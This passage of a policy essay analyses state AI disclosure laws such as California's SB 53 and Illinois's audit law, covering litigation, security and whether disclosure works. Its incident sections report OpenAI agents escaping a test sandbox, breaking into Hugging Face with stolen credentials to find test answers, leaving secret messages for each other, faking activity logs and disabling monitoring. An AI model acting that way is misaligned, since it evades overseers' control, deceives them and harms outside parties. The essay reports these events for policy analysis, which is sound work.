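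Lawsuits over the disclosures could cost companies more than writing them. Lily Li, founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that consumers could use companies' disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices. Voluntary statements carry the same risk, but a mandatory report gives plaintiffs more statements to examine.

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained that a "possible paperwork error" could lead to a $1 million fine. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but the legislature did not add a correction period. A clerical mistake is still unlikely to draw the maximum fine.

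The groups also objected that a company might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. California reasonably answers that the first report needs only a few basic facts and that the company can amend it later. The objection is stronger in New York and Illinois, where a company has 72 hours to report. New York also charges large developers for part of its AI office's costs.

### Compelled speech

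The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. How closely a court examines a disclosure law depends largely on how it classifies the speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the standards that courts use:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
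- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome.

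The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. Most disclosure laws survive this test, so companies try to show that it doesn't apply.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) gave critics of disclosure duties a possible argument against them. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test for factual, uncontroversial disclosures, partly because abortion is controversial.

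In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take positions on politically controversial subjects. But they suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies.

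The same court blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. In its view, the law required businesses to give opinions about what content was harmful. HB 286's child protection plan would have been open to a similar challenge, although Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts in Utah. The enacted laws have no counterpart to that plan.

Scientific disagreement can also make a disclosure controversial. The Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. But courts in the same circuit later struck down required warnings that acrylamide and glyphosate might cause cancer, because scientists disputed the danger.

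#### The xAI case

Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. He classified the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the lenient test from *Zauderer*, because he thought the case too different from the misleading advertisement in *Zauderer*. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he found it too early to say whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

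xAI appealed. California's Attorney General called the summaries "classic commercial speech" in a July filing, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also had support from a free-speech organization. In a brief described on its page Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argued that transparency laws can help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

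The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's challenge to AB 2013 on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's arguments and cited recent decisions on drug-price and climate disclosures. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 therefore remains in force.

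#### The climate cases

Nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

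The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. These were facts about the company that mattered to investors, so the court treated them as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It held that requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions was probably unconstitutional, because this concerned other people's conduct.

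SB 261 also failed. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the court held that climate-risk reports compel "subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue". It classified them as noncommercial speech and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure.

One judge, dissenting in part, would have blocked the emissions law entirely. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he did not think that information becomes commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. The ruling is preliminary and may still be appealed.

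#### What the rulings mean for safety frameworks

None of these decisions concerns SB 53, so the comparisons in the table are inferences from the rulings. The law's duties differ enough from one another that a court could uphold some and strike down others.

| Duty under SB 53 | Audience | Closest dispute | How it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a released model | Public | Training-data summaries | Plain facts about a product, with little room for opinion |
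| Safety framework | Public | Social media moderation reports | Describes the company's own policies, but on topics the legislature chose |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Public | Climate-risk reports | Predictions about danger, though the company's own product is the possible source |
| Incident reports and internal-use summaries | State officials | Drug-price reports | Information sent to government, some of it predictive |

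The summaries of risk assessments look most vulnerable. Larkspur has to publish its prediction of how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe, a subject that now divides politicians. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee also acknowledged "considerable disagreement among experts" about the danger of rogue AI. The climate ruling therefore makes the Libertas Institute's February complaint about compelled narratives look stronger.

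California has good replies. SB 53 requires Larkspur to summarize assessments it carried out under its own framework, using thresholds it chose. Larkspur can report that it found no catastrophic risk, if it honestly believes this. A mandatory cancer warning, by contrast, puts the government's conclusion on the company's label. California could also answer the court's point about voluntary disclosure by citing its legislative findings that developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and sometimes lacked detail.

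Catastrophic-risk reports may be harder to connect with a sale than training-data summaries. Judge Bernal classified the summaries as commercial speech because buyers could use them to choose a model. The likely victims of a biological attack, however, never bought the model. The danger to outsiders is one of the better reasons to regulate the risk, but it weakens the argument that a report about it is commercial speech. California could answer that investors and business customers also care whether a developer might cause a disaster, because the resulting lawsuits could bankrupt it.

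Courts are probably less likely to strike down a duty to report to officials than a duty to report to the public. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, Bernal distinguished between laws that make a company address the public directly and laws that make it report to government, drawing on *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision on Oregon's drug-price law. If courts strike down public risk summaries, legislatures may ask for confidential ones instead. Officials would then know more than the public about the same companies, a strange result for people who object to government influence.

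A company could win a First Amendment case against California without showing that the state was managing it, because a disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment without affecting how the company builds its models. The First Amendment can also permit a requirement that changes the company's behaviour a great deal.

### Security

The trade groups that opposed SB 53 warned that its transparency requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe". They quoted the governor's expert group, which had advised companies to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning the people who can fix them. But in the same passage, the experts said that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security. SB 53's redaction rules let companies divide their disclosures roughly this way.

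If Larkspur publishes the fact that it has a biology filter, an attacker learns little, since anyone who asks the model a dangerous question will soon run into the filter. A list of questions that get past it would be very useful to an attacker, as would the names of the employees who can copy the model's weights. Larkspur can withhold both to protect public safety or its cybersecurity.

These rules rely on the company to judge what to redact. An engineer may not notice that two harmless facts in different documents together reveal a weakness. Developers already ran this risk with voluntary system cards, and under SB 53 a nervous company can redact more. Companies are more likely to redact too much than too little, because the Attorney General can't see the redacted text without investigating. That may make the reports less useful to the public.

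Published frameworks help rivals a little more than they help attackers. A competitor could learn from Larkspur's framework which dangers Larkspur tests for and what kinds of safeguards it uses, and could copy a good idea without paying for the research. Developers that published frameworks voluntarily had already accepted this, and the law now makes their competitors publish as well.

The files held by the states are a more serious concern. California's Office of Emergency Services will hold internal-use summaries from every large developer, and offices in New York and Illinois will hold their own. A foreign intelligence service trying to learn which laboratory has the most dangerous unreleased model might find it easier to break into a state office than into each company. SB 53 requires California's office to take "all necessary precautions" but doesn't specify technical measures such as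 encryption. A breach would expose the summaries but not the full test results or model weights, which remain with the companies.

### Which duties reach furthest

Having to publish basic facts about a model at release adds almost no work for a company that already publishes a safety framework and system cards. Customers need to know the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses anyway. The largest developers also already publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but a company that used to publish a model card with little detail will have more to write.

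Incident reporting duties intrude further. Larkspur might prefer to fix its log-altering model without telling anyone, especially if no one was hurt, but it may have to report the failure even though outsiders would probably never have discovered it.

The internal-use summaries are the most intrusive of these duties, because they give officials regular information about products the company has not offered to anyone. Larkspur used to be able to use a model internally for a year without telling anyone outside what dangers it had found. Now it must send California regular summaries, although the officials who read them can't make it stop using the model.

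## Do these laws produce useful information?

Larkspur's reports to California are worth the intrusion only if someone outside the company learns from them and can act on what they learn.

### Why California chose transparency

Much of the case for disclosure comes from the expert group that Governor Newsom asked for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's conclusions without endorsing any bill.

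The group recommended transparency mainly because the industry showed "systemic opacity" about where developers got their training data, how they secured and tested models before release, and what effects the models had afterwards. A legislature that can't see any of this will struggle to write a sensible rule about it. The group also expected better information to help consumers choose products and help the public hold companies to account.

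The group's motto was "trust but verify". It argued that the state should let companies design their own tests and safeguards, because they employ most of the experts, and that outsiders should then check the companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues suggested third-party evaluations, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release, similar to the one doctors use to report drug side effects. They thought existing agencies might be able to act on such reports without new powers over AI.

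SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model, although Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* mistakenly lists independent assessments among the required contents of a safety framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act early, they may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. A disclosure law gives them evidence in the meantime, and a mistaken disclosure rule probably does less damage than a mistaken ban.

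The Carnegie report also says this approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That somewhat overstates what SB 53 allows, since the Office of Emergency Services can't demand test results and the Attorney General must open an investigation before demanding them. Cuéllar and the report's lead writer, Scott Singer, both worked on the California Report, so they were partly judging their own idea.

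### How disclosure is meant to change behaviour

Suppose Larkspur's transparency report shows that four of its own employees tested a new model for biological risk over two days, with no outside evaluator. Several groups could put pressure on the company without an official giving it an order:

- Researchers compare the report with a rival's, which describes six weeks of testing with outside biologists, and they publish the comparison.
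- A bank that was about to buy access to the model asks Larkspur for better evidence before it signs.
- The insurer that covers Larkspur's liability raises the premium or excludes biological harm from the policy.
- An employee who knows that the test never took place tells the Attorney General that the report is false.
- Legislators notice that most companies spend only a few days on such tests, and hold a hearing.

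Larkspur's managers can foresee all this, so they may lengthen the test before anyone complains.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the political scientist Archon Fung and his co-authors Mary Graham and David Weil studied when this kind of pressure works. People have to use the new information in decisions they already make, and the company has to notice and respond. Either step can fail. A bank buys a model for its price and abilities, and it isn't the likely victim of a biological attack. An insurer sets premiums from past claims, but there have been hardly any AI catastrophes.

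Employees may have more influence than customers, because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They didn't need SB 53 to learn what was happening inside their own companies, though its whistleblower rules may make it safer for some of them to speak.

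The government itself probably has the most to gain from this information. In SB 53's findings, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the California legislature wanted prompt incident reports so that officials could "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if a model developed dangerous abilities. The reports can serve that purpose even if customers never read them, provided the law covers the right incidents.

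### SB 53's first year

Nearly eleven months after SB 53 took effect, people outside the state government still can't easily tell how well companies obey it. In February, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving companies contact details to use instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

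Her doubt partly reflects the law's design, which keeps incident reports confidential and doesn't require the state's first anonymized summary until January 2027. The public could learn something from the total number of reports, whether it was zero or forty, but has gone the whole first year without it.

Outsiders have learned more from the safety policies that companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July. The comparison was possible because the promises were public. Many of them were older than SB 53, however, so little of the credit belongs to the law. Publicity also didn't stop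 the companies from weakening the promises, even though they knew outsiders could compare the old and new versions.

Ziosi and colleagues list basic choices California still faces about how the law should work, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One of the co-authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, a small sign that the office is gaining the expertise to understand what companies send it.

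### The attack on Hugging Face

The public learned of the year's best-known AI incident without SB 53. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a network whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and used stolen credentials to break in.

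Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, reports OpenAI's account that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

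#### Did SB 53 require a report?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a critical safety incident. He was right under most of the definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the provisions on loss of control and stolen weights. Nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion either.

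The provision on deception is less clear, because it exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED treats OpenAI's evaluation as exempt, but OpenAI designed it to measure hacking skill, and that isn't obviously a test designed to make a model deceive its developer.

Two weeks after Snow spoke, the AI research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. California could have argued that the deception provision applied, but it would also have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The office hasn't taken that view publicly. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

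SB 1047 would probably have required a report of the attack. Its final text gave developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about an "artificial intelligence safety incident". This included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress in 2026 and had an interest in saying so, but the bill's text supports his claim.

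#### What a report would have added

California would have learned very little from a report on the attack itself. If OpenAI's 15-day reporting period had started in the week of its announcement, it would have ended in early August, after the company had published an account. SB 53 also requires only four basic facts in a report, and OpenAI's public statement included more than that.

A report on the earlier warning signs could have been much more useful. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. If SB 53 had covered escapes from a test environment even when nobody was hurt, the state might have heard about the problem in June and could have warned federal cybersecurity officials. The timing would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident, because discovery starts the 15-day period. Mondaq points out that the act doesn't define "discover",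 so a company could say that it noticed odd behaviour in May but discovered an incident only in July.

Voluntary disclosure left other gaps. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well the company had responded. SB 53 wouldn't have required a report to fill these gaps.

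Officials who wanted that information had to use other means. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that a coalition of 15 states was calling on OpenAI to be more transparent, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company in September. In November his office said that OpenAI still hadn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and shared information.

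Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and doesn't mention SB 53. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The suit is close to what Bommasani and colleagues suggested, that existing authorities might be able to handle the risks that incident reports uncover. Here, though, the facts came from the companies, the outside investigators and the state's own inquiry.

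### Incidents that came out late

In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident, according to Mission Local, and SB 53 didn't require a report.

A reporting duty would have added more here than in the Hugging Face case, because the public heard nothing from OpenAI for about four months. But a confidential report to California wouldn't have reached the public, and it would have helped the website's owner only if an official had passed the warning on. SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell the victims when its own AI does the hacking, although California does make companies tell people when hackers may have taken their data.

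Another incident fits SB 53's definition better than the attack on Hugging Face does. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This appears to have happened in ordinary use rather than in a test. If it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it to the state within 15 days. Only OpenAI and the officials who receive such reports would know whether it filed one.

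Bonta cited OpenAI's announcement about the disabled monitoring in his lawsuit, which shows how voluntary disclosure can backfire. A company that admits a failure gives prosecutors evidence, while one that keeps quiet may look safer than it is. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and that other developers' silence didn't prove they had no such incidents. Meta has since disclosed some too. OpenAI complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The complaint is self-serving, but it is also a good argument for requiring every laboratory to report the same kinds of incident.

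OpenAI has asked for a rule of this sort. In August, a month after announcing its role in the attack, the company called on California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information.

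A duty to monitor goes further than a duty to report, because it affects how a company runs its experiments. OpenAI, whose tests had gone wrong, was asking the state for a more intrusive rule than the one it already had, perhaps to repair its reputation or make its rivals bear the same costs.

Wider reporting could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with minor incidents, which may be why it defends the current threshold. The number so far looks manageable, though. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Even if all 80 had happened in one year, that would be fewer than two reports a week. In November, an expert panel that Newsom convened recommended that companies report more kinds of incidents and do so within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt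 dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### The complaint that disclosure is too weak

Well before these incidents, some supporters of AI regulation had argued that SB 53 required too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this argument in a November 2025 policy brief, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*.

The brief objects that nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their commitments, so the group expected the state to catch only fairly egregious violations. In the Hugging Face case, Bonta opened his investigation after two companies had publicly described the attack, and he might never have learned of a less public failure.

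The group also objects that, without a minimum standard, a company could say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it doesn't consider the risk important. SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already on sale.

Some of the brief's other criticisms apply mainly to Congress. It warns that a federal version of SB 53 could become outdated because Congress takes years to amend a law, whereas California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise its own law fairly easily. The group calls SB 53 a good first step and worries mainly that Congress might stop there.

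Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* is harsher. It argues that SB 53 makes companies describe what they do without making them prove that it works, and gives the law an overall score of 1.75 out of 5 for governance, safety, accountability and data stewardship. The score is weak evidence, because the law got a low mark on data stewardship for leaving out a subject that California covers in AB 2013, its training-data law.

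More broadly, he argues that disclosure has failed elsewhere, because financial reports didn't prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels haven't solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure isn't enough by itself, but without a comparison group they can't show whether it helped.

The article is more persuasive on politics. Disclosure requires money and attention from companies but doesn't threaten their business models, so legislators can pass it when the industry would defeat anything stronger. The passage of a disclosure law is therefore weak evidence that its supporters thought disclosure would be enough. The article also raises the concern that the Attorney General has too many other responsibilities to enforce SB 53. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers from his office, so he was willing to commit staff to a prominent case, though smaller violations may not get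 the same attention.

### Does anyone use mandatory disclosures?

The best-known general case against mandatory disclosure comes from Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that such disclosure usually fails because too many things have to go right. Legislators must pick the right facts, companies must present them clearly, and people must notice, read, understand and use them. Most people don't, because each document is long and there are too many of them. Legislators keep adding more because a new disclosure costs the government little and few people oppose it.

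Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, such as a patient with a consent form or a borrower with a stack of mortgage papers. Hardly any of Larkspur's customers will read its safety framework either, but it might still be useful if a few dozen specialists read it and journalists, investors or legislators listen to them.

Several studies have found that disclosure can work when experts or the press read it:

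- *Investors.* In 1964, Congress extended financial reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) estimated that shares in the most affected companies gained 11.5 to 22.1 percent relative to similar companies between the proposal and the law taking effect. Investors evidently valued the information.
- *Polluters.* Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Hamilton (1995) found that listed companies in the first public release lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies with the largest share-price falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.
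- *Water suppliers.* Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied a federal rule that made larger water suppliers mail customers an annual report on water quality. In Massachusetts, it reduced those suppliers' violations of drinking-water rules by 30 to 44 percent.

The water study is the most encouraging for SB 53. Households usually can't choose another water supplier, so the improvement probably didn't come from customers leaving. Managers may have wanted to avoid bad publicity or complaints to local politicians. Like these households, the likely victims of an AI catastrophe can't protect themselves by choosing a different model.

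Disclosure can also encourage companies to improve a reported number without improving what it measures. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, doctors and hospitals became more selective about their patients, and sicker patients did worse. A developer whose risk reports are public could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

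AI reports are also harder to compare than reports of toxic releases, which factories give in pounds of a named chemical, or of water violations, which are judged against common legal limits. Larkspur chooses its own tests and thresholds, so its claim that a model falls below the company's danger level is hard to compare with a rival's. The California legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that reporting should be "standardized, and objective", but the act lets every developer use a different measure.

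### One critic's safeguard is another's defect

This freedom to choose is one of several features that protect managers' control and also make the disclosures less useful. The table shows how the two groups of critics could see each feature.

| Feature of SB 53 | Why it weakens the co-management objection | Why supporters of stronger rules dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses its own tests and thresholds | Officials don't decide how to judge a model | A company can set a low bar, and readers can't easily compare companies |
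| Nobody approves the safety framework | Managers don't need permission to release a model | Nobody has to check whether the safeguards work |
| The company can change its framework | Managers keep control of policy | A company can drop a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient |
| Few kinds of incident require a report | Officials don't follow everyday research | In the state's view, the attack on Hugging Face didn't count |
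| Officials can't act on reports by giving orders | The company has the final say | The state could learn of a serious danger and be unable to stop it |

A legislature can't fully satisfy both groups. If it requires a minimum level of safety, a judge or an official may have to decide whether Larkspur's model is good enough, the kind of control the Libertas Institute and other critics fear. If it lets Larkspur decide, Americans for Responsible Innovation will object that the public has no protection from a careless company.

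But some changes would give outsiders more information without letting the state decide how a company like OpenAI trains its models or when it releases them. California could publish the number of incident reports every month, make companies warn the victims of an attack, and require a report when a model escapes from a test even if nobody is hurt. Each change would add to a company's costs, and lawyers might use the reports in court.

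A common test would be a harder case, because someone would have to choose it. For fuel-economy labels, the federal government prescribes the test, and the manufacturer prints the result on every new car so that buyers can compare models. The government also sets separate fuel-economy standards, but the label doesn't stop anyone from selling an inefficient car. With a similar label for AI, Larkspur would have to publish its score on a test it hadn't chosen, but it could still release the model even if that score was the worst in the industry.

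## Do disclosure laws lead to heavier control?

Like critics, some supporters of disclosure laws describe them as a beginning. Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step. In 2026 the philanthropic group Omidyar Network told California lawmakers that two bills on AI auditing were "the next logical step", according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Critics conclude that today's modest duties matter less than the ones that may follow. On this view, Larkspur, the fictional developer, has the final say over its models now but could lose it in stages.

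### How a disclosure law could grow or stall

The critics are right only if states go from reading companies' reports to giving companies orders, and the reports themselves could lead to that. Officials who learn that several companies' models have evaded monitoring will find it hard to do nothing, and a legislature may then ban what it had only asked companies to report.

Agencies could also push for more power, because an office with staff and a budget tends to find more work for itself. The Illinois General Assembly's act requires the state's emergency management agency to recommend any changes to the law every year from 2029. It also makes large developers pay for its administration, so a bigger office need not cost taxpayers more. New York's AI office can already write rules.

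Legislatures could also cover more companies by changing one number, the computing threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. The first figure is probably too low, since developers seldom publish their computing totals. But on these estimates, a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26 would have covered about eighteen models instead of three. The revenue threshold would still exempt small companies from most of the duties.

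Other pressures work against heavier control. Companies bargain over drafts, governors veto bills, and the federal government can threaten to sue or withhold money. A disclosure law can also take the place of a stricter one, because it gives a governor a milder bill to sign.

### The record since 2024

The table gives the main state decisions in date order. Colorado's law is the only one that doesn't concern frontier models or their auditors.

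| Date | Law or bill | What happened | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it | No new duties |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Newsom signed it after lawmakers removed an audit requirement | New duties, but fewer than first proposed |
| March 2026 | Utah HB 286 | The bill failed after the White House opposed it | No new duties |
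| March 2026 | New York RAISE Act | Amendments replaced a ban on unreasonably risky releases with a safety-framework duty | Lighter than the version passed in 2025 |
| May 2026 | Colorado's 2024 AI law | The state replaced it with a narrower law | Lighter |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Governor Pritzker signed it | Similar duties to California's, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| September 2026 | California SB 813 | Newsom signed it | Optional assessments by outside bodies |
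| September 2026 | California AB 1405 | Newsom signed it | New rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one |

CSIS compared six state bills, two international frameworks and a proposal by Anthropic, and found that the heaviest state proposals had failed while more moderate ones became law. It also found that bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions as they moved toward passage. It suggests that the final version of California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had settled on a modest law, New York and Massachusetts rewrote their bills to resemble it. If so, disclosure rules replaced stricter ones in New York instead of leading to them.

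The finding rests on a small sample of six bills, and the analysis stops in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Illinois is a partial exception, because its lawmakers kept an audit duty that California and New York had dropped.

Colorado shows that a state can retreat from heavier regulation. Its 2024 law would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked for changes. Lawmakers postponed it, then replaced it before its main duties took effect. President Trump's December 2025 executive order had criticized the law, so federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Polis's doubts came first. The episode is a poor test of the claim that disclosure is a first step toward heavier control, because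 Colorado started with a duty of care rather than disclosure alone.

Illinois's law looks like better evidence for the critics. A client note from the law firm Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes a move "from transparency to verification". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the act goes a significant step further than the laws in California and New York.

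But the dates don't fit the idea that disclosure exposed problems that led to audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a bill that Representative Daniel Didech introduced in February 2025, called for yearly audits before any state had enacted a frontier disclosure law. The legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and before California had published anything from its incident reports. Illinois had no earlier disclosure law of its own and adopted disclosure and audits together.

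California's law probably still made it easier for Illinois to require audits. Illinois lawmakers could copy a text that companies had already accepted and argue only about one addition. The record supports this milder form of the critics' claim.

Industry bargaining didn't stop the audits, because some of the industry wanted them. The Assembly committee reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315. The bill passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The companies may have thought that audits would make their claims more believable, or that having to pay for them would be harder on rivals. Either way, the state doesn't seem to have imposed the audits on a united industry.

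### How an Illinois audit will work

Larkspur will choose its own auditor and pay for the audit. No official has to approve the choice. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and Larkspur can't make the fee depend on the result.

The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of everything Larkspur has published under the act. But Larkspur can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on site, take no notes or copies, and keep what it learns confidential. These precautions make leaks less likely, but they could also make the audit harder, since an auditor without notes may struggle to back up a criticism that Larkspur disputes.

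The auditor must say whether Larkspur has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and honest statements. If Larkspur released a model whose biology filter missed the 95 percent target in the company's framework, the auditor would have to describe and explain any material deviation and make any recommendations for better compliance, but would not have to judge whether 95 percent was a good target.

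The word "substantially" lets an auditor overlook trivial breaches, such as a ten-day safety review finished in nine days, but the penalty clause has no exception for them.

One part of the audit reaches further into management than anything in SB 53. The auditor must assess Larkspur's internal controls in detail, including how the company appoints and "empowers" the senior people responsible for them. The auditor could therefore report that Larkspur's head of safety has no power to delay a release. CSIS observes that legislatures have mostly avoided requiring companies to put named executives in charge of safety. Illinois doesn't require this either, but it does require an outside auditor to assess whatever arrangement the company has chosen.

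Larkspur then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. If they ask to see the report, Larkspur may still make the redactions the act permits, so the auditor will normally know more about the company than the state does.

A bad audit report has no automatic consequences. Larkspur doesn't have to follow the recommendations, replace anyone or withdraw a model. The Attorney General can use the report as a lead and sue over the underlying violation. Failing to have an audit carries the same maximum fines. Injured people could also use a bad report in a lawsuit.

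CSIS worries that penalties on auditors could discourage independent researchers from auditing. The penalty clause in the enacted Illinois law names only developers, so the risk is smaller than CSIS suggests. Auditors could still face claims from clients under ordinary contract law.

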